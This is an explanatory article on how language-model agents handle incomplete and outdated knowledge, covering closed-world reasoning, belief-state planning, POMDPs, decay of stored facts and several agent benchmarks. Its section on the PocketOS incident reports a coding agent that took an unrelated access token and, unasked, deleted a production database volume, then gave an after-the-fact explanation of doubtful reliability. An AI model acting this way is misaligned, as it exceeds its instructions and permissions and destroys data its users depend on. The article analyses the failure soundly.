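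| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 52.4 |

The models' typical error is to answer "unknown" when the prompt specifies that its information on that kind of fact is complete. This error accounts for about 41 of Mistral Medium's 42 wrong answers in a run. When the models had to choose an action instead of a truth value, the same error led them to ask needless questions. Mistral Medium and the two DeepSeek models asked for more information in 21 to 23 per cent of the cases where they should have refused the request.

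Needless questions waste time, but an agent with write access can do more harm by treating something's absence from an incomplete source as proof that it doesn't exist, because the agent may then delete or change things wrongly. In another test with two sources, only one of them complete, DeepSeek V4 Flash made this error in 30 per cent of the cases that allowed it, Mistral Small in 8 per cent and Llama 4 Scout in 3 per cent. The other three models never made it.

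Another test changed the list of complete facts during a conversation. The list covered nothing at first, then everything, then a smaller set. When the smaller set still covered the fact in question, the answer should have stayed "false", but Mistral Small went back to "unknown" 79 per cent of the time and Llama 4 Scout did so 97 per cent of the time.

Belardinelli and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these scores don't show how the strongest current agents behave. Llama 4 Maverick, from 2025, got nearly everything right, which suggests that the questions are clear and that the task doesn't need a frontier model. The prompts also specify which facts are complete, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can work that out for itself, as the agent with 50 files has to do from a page limit.

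### Preconditions nobody listed

All three rules apply to a question that somebody has thought to ask. In 1980 John McCarthy described a harder case, the qualification problem, which is that no list of an action's preconditions is complete because someone can always think of another requirement. For example, a person can cross a river in a rowboat only if the oars and rowlocks are present and unbroken and fit each other.

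The agent's plan to delete the volume had three preconditions. It could also have required that the snapshot be readable, that the key to decrypt it still exist, that no start-up script expect the volume, and that no court have ordered the company to preserve the data. An agent that deletes the volume after checking only its three conditions makes a closed-world assumption about the list itself, because it treats any obstacle not on the list as nonexistent. When an agent lists files, a full page of results is a sign that there may be more, but a list of preconditions has no page limit and so gives no similar sign that it is incomplete.

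People also assume that nothing unusual stands in the way until they see a sign of it. Without this default, they could not even row across a river, because they could never check everything that might go wrong. The default works well when a failed attempt does no damage, as when a rower discovers at the bank that an oar is missing. But a deletion can succeed even when an unlisted condition fails, and the first sign of trouble may come weeks later, when someone needs the data.

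### Knowing a fact before acting on it

Some preconditions concern what the agent knows. Robert Moore, who worked on the logic of knowledge and action in the late 1970s and 1980s, used the example of a safe. Dialling the combination opens it, and anyone can know that, but only a person who knows the actual numbers can do it. If $K$ stands for "the agent knows that", the two kinds of knowledge are

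$$K(\exists x\, Comb(x)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exists x\, K(Comb(x)).$$

The formula on the left means that the agent knows the safe has some combination. The formula on the right means that there is a particular combination that the agent knows is correct. To open the safe, the agent needs the second kind of knowledge, which is called a knowledge precondition. McCarthy and Hayes's caller was in the same position, because knowing that the other person has a telephone number isn't enough to dial it.

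The softbots' description of "ls" marks three preconditions "satisfy", including that the softbot is in the right directory, and a fourth, the directory's path name, "find-out". The distinction matters when an agent can change the thing it should be reading. An agent that needs the volume's label to be "test" could meet that condition by relabeling the volume, but it would learn nothing about whether customers depend on the data. It needs to find out what the label is and how it got there.

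De Giacomo and Levesque show in *Two Approaches to Efficient Open-World Reasoning* that a program that senses the facts it needs in time can reason with a simple procedure that is otherwise correct only when its knowledge is complete.

Most software makes an agent supply only the information required by its input fields. A delete command, for example, won't run without a volume identifier, though the agent may supply the wrong one. The command has no field for what the volume holds or who uses it, so an agent can run it without knowing either.

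### Inferring preconditions from a tool's documentation

Most tools come with a description of their inputs but no list of preconditions. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) had language models infer the preconditions, effects and risk level of 100 made-up tools for calendars, email, documents and similar work, and compared the results with a hand-written key. The precondition and effect scores below combine the share of inferred items that are in the key with the share of the key's items that the model found. A perfect score is 1. The first four rows are averages over several models.

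| What the model saw | Preconditions | Effects | Entire description matches the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 44% |
| The same plus input and output format | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
| The same plus short documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |
| Documentation plus records of past runs (Claude Opus 4.8) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 77% |

Once the models could see a tool's input and output format, they did better on preconditions than on effects. Several models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the correct effect in the hand-written key was the identifier of a particular event, which the next tool needs. The models could see this identifier in records of past runs that included the state before and after each call. Babu and Iyer then used Claude Opus 4.8's descriptions to show an agent only the tool it needed next. Agents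 completed 98 per cent of 102 simulated tasks this way, compared with 99 per cent using the key and 78 per cent when they could see all 100 tools.

The perfect score for preconditions doesn't mean the models solved the qualification problem. In this test, a precondition is something the tool needs, such as an event identifier, and most of these can probably be read from the input format. The models also had to choose from a fixed vocabulary, so a condition like "nobody else needs this file" could appear only if the designers had included a term for it. Failed runs are the best evidence of a missing precondition, but the records came mainly from successful ones. In the first four rows, the models averaged only 63 to 67 per cent on the risk level, which is more directly relevant to a deletion.

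### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The most detailed account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, PocketOS's test copy of its system. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It looked for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, which held production data.

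The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

According to Crane, the agent had observed the credential mismatch and the token. It also had a volume identifier, since the command contained one, but Crane doesn't say where the agent got it. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent had observed which environments used the volume.

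The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging. If it had seen the volume linked to staging and seen no mention of production, it made a closed-world inference from a source that nobody had declared complete. Under either the open-world or the local rule, the answer would have been "unknown", which is a reason to look or to ask. Crane had made a similar inference about the token. PocketOS had created it to add and remove web domains, and Railway gave no warning that it could do more, so the company stored it without knowing that it could also delete volumes.

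Railway's systems allowed the deletion. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says the token had the widest access possible. The delete command took effect at once, whereas deleting the volume through Railway's website would have given the customer 48 hours to change their mind. The command also removed the volume's backups from view. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a production volume through the same command. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) wrote that a database had two volumes attached at the same path, and the customer deleted the wrong one while trying to fix the conflict. The post doesn't mention an AI agent.

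Accounts of the PocketOS case disagree on several points:

- **Whether the data came back.** Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, describes three months of records as permanently lost, and Techzine reports that PocketOS couldn't fully recover them. Crane's post, which both draw on, came before the recovery. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since restored all the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) likewise reports an apparently full recovery.
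- **Where the agent was working.** Jacobs has PocketOS using it on live infrastructure, while Crane puts the task in staging. Both could be partly right, since the task was in staging but the token reached production.
- **Whether staging and production shared the volume.** LatestLY's *AI Goes Rogue!* (2026) reports that they did. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab states this. If it's true, the agent picked a volume that staging really did use and missed the other user. If not, it picked the wrong volume.
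- **Whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token.** Crane writes that Railway offered none. Abdelwahab lists types limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

The agent's wrong belief explains only part of this case. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, so the deletion would have exceeded its instructions even if it had affected only staging.

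The claim that the agent guessed about staging comes from the agent itself. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed and had not checked whether environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. Many reports quote this reply as a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* instead advises caution about details that a chatbot reports about itself.

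The reply isn't evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model asked to explain a failure writes a plausible explanation from the text in front of it. A different model given the same log could have written much the same one. The agent may have believed that the volume belonged to staging, or it may never have considered which environment the volume belonged to. In either case it would have issued the same command and could have written the same apology. Some parts of the reply can be checked against a full session log, such as whether the agent opened Railway's documentation or looked up the volume before deleting it.

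## Planning when the state is only partly observed

An agent that has marked a fact as unknown still has to choose an action. Planning theorists start from the belief state, the set of all states that fit what the agent knows. For example, an agent may not know whether a machine has the storage volume attached or whether a snapshot holds everything on the volume. These two facts allow four combinations, and if the agent assumes nothing about what happened overnight, its belief state contains all four.

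### Plans that never look

A conformant plan is a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every state in the belief state, without any observation along the way. Suppose the goal is to delete a volume and keep its data in a snapshot. If detaching a free volume does nothing, and the snapshot command returns only when the copy is complete, then three actions are enough. The plan detaches the volume, takes the snapshot and deletes the volume.

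| Action | States still possible afterwards |
|---|---|
| (Start) | Attached or free, backup complete or incomplete |
| Detach the volume | Free, backup complete or incomplete |
| Take a snapshot | Free, backup complete |
| Delete the volume | Deleted, data in the snapshot |

The belief state shrinks although the agent reads nothing, because each action turns several possible states into one. If $B$ is the belief state before action $a$, the belief state afterwards is

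$$B' = \{\, s' : s' \text{ is a possible result of } a \text{ in some } s \in B \,\}.$$

The agent never finds out whether a machine was using the volume. If one was, the plan has taken away its disk. If the goal also requires that no machine lose a disk it is using, there is no conformant plan, because the agent can't make sure the volume is free without checking or detaching it.

### Plans that branch

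A contingent plan can include observations and continue differently depending on what they show:

1. Read the volume's status.
2. If it is "available", take a snapshot and delete the volume.
3. If it is "in use", leave the volume alone and ask its owner.

After an observation $o$, the planner keeps only the states that could have produced it:

$$B'_o = \{\, s \in B' : o \text{ is possible in } s \,\}.$$

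On the "available" branch, two states remain possible, but the snapshot makes deletion safe in both. On the "in use" branch, the agent leaves the volume alone. A planner that requires deletion in every branch would reject this plan, so the designer has to state the goal as "deleted safely, or left as it was".

A set of possible states doesn't record how likely each state is, so the plan is the same whether volumes get taken once in ten nights or once in ten thousand. Unreliable readings are a worse problem. If a status check is wrong 5 per cent of the time, every reading is possible in every state, so no reading rules out any state and the agent learns nothing from the check. Rintanen's *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions* describes the use of probabilities as the main division in the field. Non-probabilistic planners look for plans that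 reach the goal and ignore probabilities, while probabilistic planners usually work with expected costs or rewards.

### Adding probabilities

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, gives every possibility a number. It consists of

- a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and a set of observations $O$;
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
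- $Z(o \mid s', a)$, the probability of observing $o$ if the action led to $s'$;
- $R(s, a)$, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less;
- a starting belief state $b_0$, which is now a probability for each state.

After each action the agent updates its belief state in two steps. It first predicts how the state may have changed, then corrects the prediction using the observation:

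$$\bar b(s') = \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s), \qquad b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s', a)\, \bar b(s')}{\sum_{s''} Z(o \mid s'', a)\, \bar b(s'')}.$$

Suppose the volume was certainly free yesterday, and there is a 0.1 chance per day that someone takes it. The prediction for today is 0.9 free and 0.1 taken. The agent now runs a check that is right 95 per cent of the time, and the result is "free". The correction gives

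$$b'(\text{free}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.9}{0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.855}{0.86} \approx 0.994.$$

If the result is "taken", the same calculation gives a probability of $0.045/0.14$, or about 0.32, that the volume is free. The probability is this high because false alarms are about half as common here as real takings. A second "taken" reading would lower it to about 0.02 if the two errors are independent, but they wouldn't be if the tool returned the same cached copy both times.

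Without the prediction step, the belief would still be 1 when the check ran. The correction couldn't change it, because multiplying a zero probability of "taken" by the likelihood of the reading still gives zero. An agent that skips the prediction step therefore applies the persistence default in every update, and it would stay certain even after a "taken" reading. The step is easy to leave out. *Belief-State Engine* fixes an earlier version of its own algorithm, which had omitted it by mistake.

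The belief state contains everything in the history that matters for choosing well, so an ideal agent could throw away its log and keep only $b$. The best achievable value from a belief state satisfies

$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s b(s) R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b, a)\, V^*(b_{a,o}) \Big],$$

where $b_{a,o}$ is the updated belief state after action $a$ and observation $o$. Looking can be worthwhile because of the second sum. If different readings would lead the agent to different later actions, the average over them can exceed what it would get by acting at once.

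### How hard these problems are

Complexity theorists classify a problem by how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the length $n$ of its description. In the table, "complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. PSPACE problems need memory that grows only polynomially. EXPSPACE problems can need exponential memory, and 2-EXP problems can need time that grows like $2^{2^n}$.

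| Kind of planning | What the agent observes | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Needs nothing, as the start and all effects are certain | PSPACE-complete |
| Conformant | Nothing | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Contingent | Part of the state | 2-EXP-complete |
| POMDP, limited number of steps, every state listed | Part of the state, with errors | PSPACE-complete |
| POMDP, no limit on steps | Part of the state, with errors | Undecidable |

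Tom Bylander proved the result for classical planning in 1994. In *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (2004), Rintanen proved the result for contingent plans that must succeed with certainty and gave a new proof that conformant planning is EXPSPACE-hard. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis studied POMDPs with a limited number of steps in 1987. In 1999, Omid Madani and colleagues showed that without such a limit, no algorithm can always find an optimal plan.

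The limited POMDP looks as easy as classical planning only because its description is much longer, since it lists every state. Descriptions in classical, conformant and contingent planning list facts instead, and $n$ yes-or-no facts make $2^n$ states. Ten facts give 1,024 states, which a computer can handle easily. But those states form about $10^{308}$ sets, and a conformant or contingent planner may have to search among those sets. If the planner assigns probabilities to the states, there are infinitely many belief states.

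These results all concern the worst case. Anyone can solve the volume problem by hand, and many practical problems are closer to it than to the constructions in the proofs. Still, provably no program, including a language model, can solve every conformant or contingent planning problem in polynomial time. Working planners therefore compromise. *Belief-State Engine* lists several ways to do this, including computing values for only a sample of the belief states the agent might reach, and simulating many random futures from the current one. These methods still need the POMDP's probabilities, or at least a simulator that follows them.

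### Shortcuts that leave out looking

The simplest compromise is to pick the most likely state and plan as if it were certain. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.9 to a volume being free deletes it, and would do the same at 0.51. Because the planner treats the state as known, checking first would only add time to the plan.

QMDP, which Michael Littman and colleagues introduced in 1995, looks more careful because it uses the whole belief state. It chooses the action

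$$\arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\, Q(s, a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting with perfect knowledge of the state for ever after. That assumption makes the planner easy to compute, and it also removes the reason to look.

Suppose that deleting a free volume is worth 10, deleting a volume in use costs 100, a check costs 1, and waiting a minute or leaving the volume alone costs nothing. Let $\gamma$ be 0.95 per step, and ignore the tiny chance that somebody takes the volume during that minute. QMDP then works from these values:

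| Action | If free | If taken | Average at belief 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 10 | −100 | −1 |
| Wait a minute | 9.5 | 0 | 8.55 |
| Check | 8.5 | −1 | 7.55 |

QMDP avoids the rash deletion but waits, because it assumes the state will be fully observed a minute later. Nothing has changed by then, so it waits again, never deletes the volume and earns 0. An agent that checks once and deletes the volume only if the check returns "free" earns an expected $0.95 \times (0.855 \times 10 - 0.005 \times 100) - 1$, or about 6.6.

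QMDP sometimes chooses to observe when that loses the least reward of the ways to delay a risky choice, but it assigns no value to the information the observation reveals.

Language model planners can have a similar blind spot. In *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, Fang and Ke (2025) built tasks in which the usual assumptions fail. In one, a robot arm always lands a fixed distance from where it was told to move. In another, the agent doesn't know what is in its inventory until it inspects it. Their method prompts the model to investigate before it plans. With Gemini Flash 2.0, it solved 80 per cent of these arm tasks, while the best of four other methods solved 6 per cent. When the agent had to stack a single tower with an unknown inventory, the scores were 62 and 22 per cent.

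With GPT-4o, the method's advantage on the arm shrank to 22 per cent against 12, and on a harder stacking task it did worse than a rival method, at 26 per cent against 50. Looking first reveals the problem, but the model still has to plan around it. Both models are now old. The prompt leaves the model to work out whether a particular check is worth making.

### A transcript in place of a belief state

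Until the program shortens it, an LLM agent's transcript contains the actions and observations from which an ideal agent would compute its belief state. The model doesn't necessarily compute that state before choosing an action, so two transcripts that justify the same belief state can lead to different actions if one is longer or lists the observations in a different order. *Belief-State Engine* makes this its main criticism of current agents, which it describes as accumulating text without tracking probabilities.

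*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in mazes. The model saw a grid with most cells hidden. Cells within three steps of the model appeared unless a wall blocked them, and then stayed on the map. The model also had the whole conversation and a list of its past positions and moves. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already uncovered. More reasoning effort didn't help. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, avoided the walls but still backtracked and returned to known dead ends. Its written reasoning focused on its current position and largely ignored where it had been.

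Arghal and colleagues report no rates for any of this. They used fully visible mazes for their main experiments because they had tried partly hidden ones and judged the models too poor at them. They suspect the models had seen little training on such problems. It also isn't clear that the models' beliefs were at fault, because the map showed the dead ends, and a model can understand a maze correctly and still explore it badly.

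*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides proper measurements in a simpler maze. An agent must fetch a coin from a named room in a nine-room building. It knows its own location and the coin's, but not which rooms connect. Aggressive agents guess the missing connections, plan a full route to the coin, and replan when a move fails. Conservative agents use only connections they have observed and plan towards an intermediate goal, such as entering an unexplored room. Some aggressive runs also received accurate statistics about the buildings, for example that room 3 is directly west of room 8 in 83 per cent of them.

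Each model attempted 100 problems under each condition and solved at least 99. The table gives the average number of failed attempts per problem, then the average number of calls to the model.

| Model | Aggressive | Aggressive with statistics | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | 3.10 / 4.09 | 1.47 / 2.47 | 0.03 / 4.23 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.69 / 3.68 | 1.51 / 2.51 | 0.09 / 4.43 |
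| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.61 / 3.61 | 1.62 / 2.62 | 0.00 / 4.45 |

Guessing without statistics saved less than one call per problem and caused around three failures. With statistics, it saved nearly two calls and still caused about one and a half failures. A mixed strategy, which starts out aggressive and turns conservative after some failures, fell in between, with about one failure and three calls per problem when it had the statistics. In this maze a failed move only produces an error message, so the saved calls may justify the failures. An agent that guesses about a volume before deleting it may get no error message. Huang and colleagues recommend conservative planning where failures are harmful or irreversible, though they haven't tested this advice outside their two simulated settings.

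In the first mazes, three fairly small models explored nine named rooms almost without error when the prompt told them to rely only on what they had observed. Despite GPT-5.1's problems on the hidden grids, language models can explore unknown territory, at least when it is small and the instructions are explicit.

### When the model writes the state down

Huang and colleagues also tested agents that write a formal description of the maze for a classical planner to solve. The notation, PDDL, descends from STRIPS and can only include a connection or leave it out, so it cannot record that a connection is 83 per cent likely. Aggressive agents with statistics tended to write the likelier connections as facts. Huang and colleagues call this over-reliance, although the notation hardly allows anything else. The planner then works from a single assumed state, which has the drawbacks already described.

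When statistics were available, Gemini-3-Flash's failures from contradicting facts it already had rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem. In some of these cases, the model re-added a likely connection after observing that it was absent. The increase in failures is harder to attribute to the notation.

Writing the state to a file didn't keep it up to date either. DeepSeek-Flash's conservative version averaged 1.59 failed attempts per problem, and in 1.52 of those the file placed the agent in the wrong room. The model had usually copied the starting location unchanged from the previous file. This happened even when the agent had the full map from the start. The conservative version solved 69 of 100 such problems in its single attempt, while the aggressive version solved all of them. The STRIPS rule would have updated the location automatically.

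### The Belief-State Engine

*Belief-State Engine* moves the belief update entirely out of the language model. Ordinary code stores the POMDP's probabilities and runs the predict and correct steps after every action. The model receives a fixed task description and the current probabilities, but not the log, and picks an action. Two histories with the same belief state therefore produce the same prompt, and the paper's mathematical guarantee amounts to this consistency. The guarantee doesn't imply that the model chooses well, and it no longer holds if the model also receives the log.

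The main test is a standard puzzle with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. Listening gives a reading of which door hides the tiger, and the reading is correct 85 per cent of the time. GPT-4o played 40 rounds of each of three versions, always with one reading before its first move. In the first version it saw only the latest reading, in the second it kept its own summary of the situation in plain English, and in the third it saw the engine's probabilities.

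The first two versions opened a door immediately in every round and were right in 32 of 40. The third listened 1.45 more times on average and was right in 38. Listening again was the better choice because, at a belief of 0.85, opening a door has an expected reward of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$, while listening has a reward of $-1$. A second reading that agrees with the first raises the belief to 0.97, and the expected reward of opening a door rises to about 6.7.

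This is thin evidence for the engine. In a separate run with the same settings, the version with probabilities was right in only 21 of 25 rounds (84 per cent), hardly better than the other two. On a larger task with 64 states, in which the agent attacks a network of six machines, the version with its own English summary had the highest average score, but the differences were too small to be meaningful. The study ran only two of its six planned comparison agents. The four it left out included a ReAct agent with a growing log, so the results don't show that an explicit belief state beats the transcript most agents use.

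The test also provides little evidence about stale beliefs, because listening doesn't move the tiger and, in the network task, the program never changed the machines' hidden condition. When the study removed the prediction step, the tiger results barely changed, with 23 of 25 rounds right. Removing the correction step left the agent listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 rounds. The experiment therefore tests whether GPT-4o can use a probability, which it often could, but not whether the engine copes when somebody else changes the hidden state.

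### Belief states in words

Other designs keep an explicit belief state without probabilities. *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full log with a short record of the user's request, a sentence on the task's progress, the actions already tried at this stage, the actions now available, and any observations the model chose to keep. At each step, the model decides whether to save the latest observation, updates the progress sentence and picks an action.

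An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 81.0 per cent of tasks across eight simulated environments, taking 9.5 steps on average. The best earlier model trained on the same recorded runs completed 65.4 per cent. Most of the improvement probably comes from the training. Jiang and colleagues added their changes one at a time to a smaller model doing household tasks. Its success rate rose from 48.5 to 84.5 per cent while it still read its full history. Replacing the history with the short record raised the rate to 90.0 per cent and halved the text the model had to read.

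The record therefore saves resources and modestly improves accuracy. It would be less reliable for tracking the volume, because any observation the model decides not to keep is lost. The record also has no timestamps, so "the volume is unattached" would look the same on the second day as on the first.

*EvoBelief* separates the agent's beliefs about the current situation from what it has learned about how the environment works. The beliefs about the situation are wiped after each task. The learned knowledge is a list of rules of the form "if this condition holds and the agent does this, that will happen". A new rule can guide a prediction or a plan only after enough separate tasks, objects and tests have supported it. A counterexample narrows the rule, further ones can suspend it, and a rule that has lost all its support is retired.

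One test changes the environment without telling the agent. In a series of 40 tasks, the agent must unlock a door and lift a box, and after the twentieth task a different key opens the door. In one variant, the agent can lift the box only if the door is shut and its hands are empty. On this variant, *EvoBelief* using Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 62 per cent of tasks before the switch and 95 per cent after it. The first figure is lower because the agent used some early tasks for experiments. The same system without learned rules solved none. The designers had used these series during development, but on new ones *EvoBelief* solved 69.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 1.3 per cent without learned rules.

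The agent in *EvoBelief* does recover from a stale belief, but the belief is about a rule rather than a passing fact such as who has the volume attached. The recovery also depends on experiments, and without them success fell to the level of the system without learned rules. Trying the wrong key uses up a few moves, whereas the equivalent experiment on a storage account would be to delete a volume and see whether anyone still needed it. *EvoBelief* suggests risk limits or human approval where an experiment could be costly or irreversible.

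### The price of a model

*Belief-State Engine* argues that today's agents lack an explicit belief state, and that longer reasoning over raw text can't replace one. It is right that a transcript doesn't contain one, but planning with a belief state requires someone to specify the states, probabilities and rewards. The rules of the tiger puzzle provide all of these, while for a cloud account someone would have to work them out.

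Rough probabilities are often good enough. If the chance that somebody takes the volume overnight is 0.3 rather than the assumed 0.1, the belief that it is free after a "free" reading falls from 0.994 to 0.978. An engineer could estimate the chance more accurately than that by counting attachments in last month's records.

A missing state does more damage. The two-state model has no entry for a volume that somebody used overnight and then released, as the colleague did. Suppose half of the volumes taken overnight are free again by morning. The prediction becomes 0.9 untouched, 0.05 attached and 0.05 used and released. The last kind also reads as "free", so after the check the probabilities are

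$$\frac{0.855}{0.905} \approx 0.945, \qquad \frac{0.0025}{0.905} \approx 0.003, \qquad \frac{0.0475}{0.905} \approx 0.052.$$

The chance that the agent is about to destroy something has risen from 0.6 to 5.5 per cent. Repeating the check can't bring it below about 5 per cent, because an untouched volume and a released one give the same readings. The agent would need a different observation, such as the record of who attached the volume. This problem isn't visible in the smaller model, because the engine flags only readings that its model rules out, and "free" was always possible.

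The other difficulty is size, because the engine's basic update compares every state with every other. Twenty yes-or-no facts about an account make about a million states, so a full table for one action would have about a trillion entries. Approximations and treating unrelated facts separately both help, but each is another modelling decision that could be wrong. A developer could have a language model write the POMDP, but the engine's guarantee would then hold only for the model's description of the account, which might be inaccurate.

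This work is worthwhile for a company whose agent only clears out storage, since the agent would use the same model thousands of times. A general assistant keeps encountering new systems and can't wait for someone to estimate the probabilities for each one. When a good reading is available, a contingent plan takes less work because it needs only a list of the states that would make the action harmful and, for each state, an observation that would rule it out. For the volume, the contingent plan and the POMDP both have the agent look before deleting. The contingent plan still depends on somebody listing "used and released" as one of the harmful states.

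## How stored beliefs go out of date

The POMDP example assumed a 0.1 chance per day that someone takes the volume. An agent that last looked an hour ago or three days ago needs a different probability, which the persistence default can't provide because it ignores elapsed time.

Dean and Kanazawa (1989), in *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection*, replaced the persistence default with a probability that a fact still holds, which falls over time. In their example, a commuter leaves a newspaper on a train. The commuter can easily predict that the paper will be gone by the next ride, but not who will take it or when. A planner that follows the persistence default would still predict that the paper is there, because it can drop a belief only after predicting a specific event that makes the belief false.

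### A survival curve for each kind of fact

In Dean and Kanazawa's scheme, every kind of fact has a survivor function, which gives the probability that a fact is still true some time after the planner last knew it to be true. The simplest version assumes that the fact changes at a constant rate $\lambda$. Divide the elapsed time $t$ into $n$ short intervals. The chance of a change in each is about $\lambda t/n$, so the fact survives all of them with probability $(1 - \lambda t/n)^n$. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

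$$\Pr(\text{still true after } t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Dean and Kanazawa's planner was a robot foreman loading trucks at a factory. In one of their rules, the probability that a truck is still at the dock drops by 5 per cent every 15 minutes, which leaves a probability of 81 per cent after one hour and 19 per cent after eight.

For the volume, a 0.1 chance per day means $e^{-\lambda} = 0.9$, so $\lambda$ is about 0.105 per day. The last column of the table is for an action with five preconditions that each change independently at this rate, so their probabilities multiply.

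| Time since the reading | One belief is wrong | All five beliefs still hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 98% |
| 1 day | 10% | 59% |
| 3 days | 27% | 21% |
| 7 days | 52% | 2.5% |

After three days each belief is still probably true, but the agent should expect at least one of the five to be false.

A planner can estimate the rates from records. If it has seen $n$ trucks come and go, it can start the curve at 1 and lower it by $1/n$ at each length of time after which one of them left. But a single curve can hide large differences. Dean and Kanazawa point out that a human foreman eventually learns which drivers are patient. Similarly, a volume that nobody has touched for a year is probably safer than one that a team uses every week.

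*Springdrift* (2026), a system for running long-lived agents, uses the same formula but by default halves its confidence in a stored fact every 30 days, whatever the fact. A three-day-old reading of the volume would keep 93 per cent of its original confidence, compared with 73 per cent at the volume's own rate. Confidence in the volume's creation date would halve in a month, although the date can't change. *Caching for the Future* (2026) estimates a separate decay rate for each memory from the type of content. This improved answers about facts that go out of date, but the gains were smaller with stronger models, and results got worse on tasks that required consolidating facts.

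### When a constant rate misleads

The formula gives the chance that a fact has never changed, which is too pessimistic for a fact that can change back. Suppose that volumes become attached at rate $\lambda$ and free again at rate $\mu$. The chance that a volume now free will be free after time $t$ is

$$\frac{\mu}{\lambda+\mu} + \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}\, e^{-(\lambda+\mu)t}.$$

If attachments last half a day on average, $\mu$ is 2 per day, and the probability that the volume reads as free never falls below 95 per cent. The probability that nobody has attached it since the reading has no such floor, and drops to 73 per cent after three days. In another 22 per cent of cases, the volume reads as free at that point, but someone has used it and the backup may be incomplete. The agent's belief about the backup therefore goes out of date much faster than its belief about the status, even though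 the same events can make both false.

Robot mapping has the same problem. *Perpetua* (2025) criticises a standard method, the persistence filter, for treating a vanished feature as permanently gone and for requiring someone to supply the filter's rates in advance.

Scheduled changes don't fit a constant rate either. If a retention rule deletes snapshots after exactly seven days, a snapshot is certain to exist until then. A constant rate with the same average lifetime would give a 13 per cent chance that the snapshot had gone after one day, and a 32 per cent chance that it still existed after eight. Dean and Kanazawa gave the example of an announcement that the factory closes in 15 minutes, which sends several drivers away at once. They suggested treating a sudden drop in the recorded curve as a sign that the planner is missing an event.

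Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the facts are independent. Dean and Kanazawa assumed independence for simplicity, and the figure of 21 per cent depends on it. If a single event, such as a team moving into the test environment, would make all five preconditions false together, the chance that they all still hold after three days is 73 per cent. When facts are linked, one observation can also change the probability of several. An agent that finds a new "production" label on the volume should become less sure about the backup and the manager's approval as well, but a model that assumes independence would leave both probabilities unchanged.

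### Whether agents allow for elapsed time

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents allow for the time that has passed since they last used a tool. Its dataset, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations in which an agent has already used a tool and the user then asks something that the earlier result could answer. The agent can reply from the old result or call the tool again. The 76 scenarios range from archives and published specifications, which hardly change, to stock markets and auctions, which change within seconds. Each conversation has three versions that differ only in the time gap before the last question, and what counts as a short or long gap depends on the scenario.

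At least five people judged each of the 5,592 versions. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 on which the judges had a clear preference, 1,112 for calling the tool and 1,904 for answering directly. A model's score is the average of how often it calls the tool when the judges preferred that and how often it answers directly when they preferred that. A model that always calls the tool, never calls it or chooses at random scores 50 per cent.

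The 18 models tested included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and open models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. Without timestamps, the best scored just above 55 per cent, which is unsurprising because the three versions then look the same. With a timestamp on every message, no model got above 65 per cent. Most models responded to timestamps by calling tools more often, even when people thought it unnecessary. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, so they may have been using the number of turns to estimate roughly how old their information was. Fewer than 4 per cent of the Qwen3 models' reasoning traces contained a timestamp.

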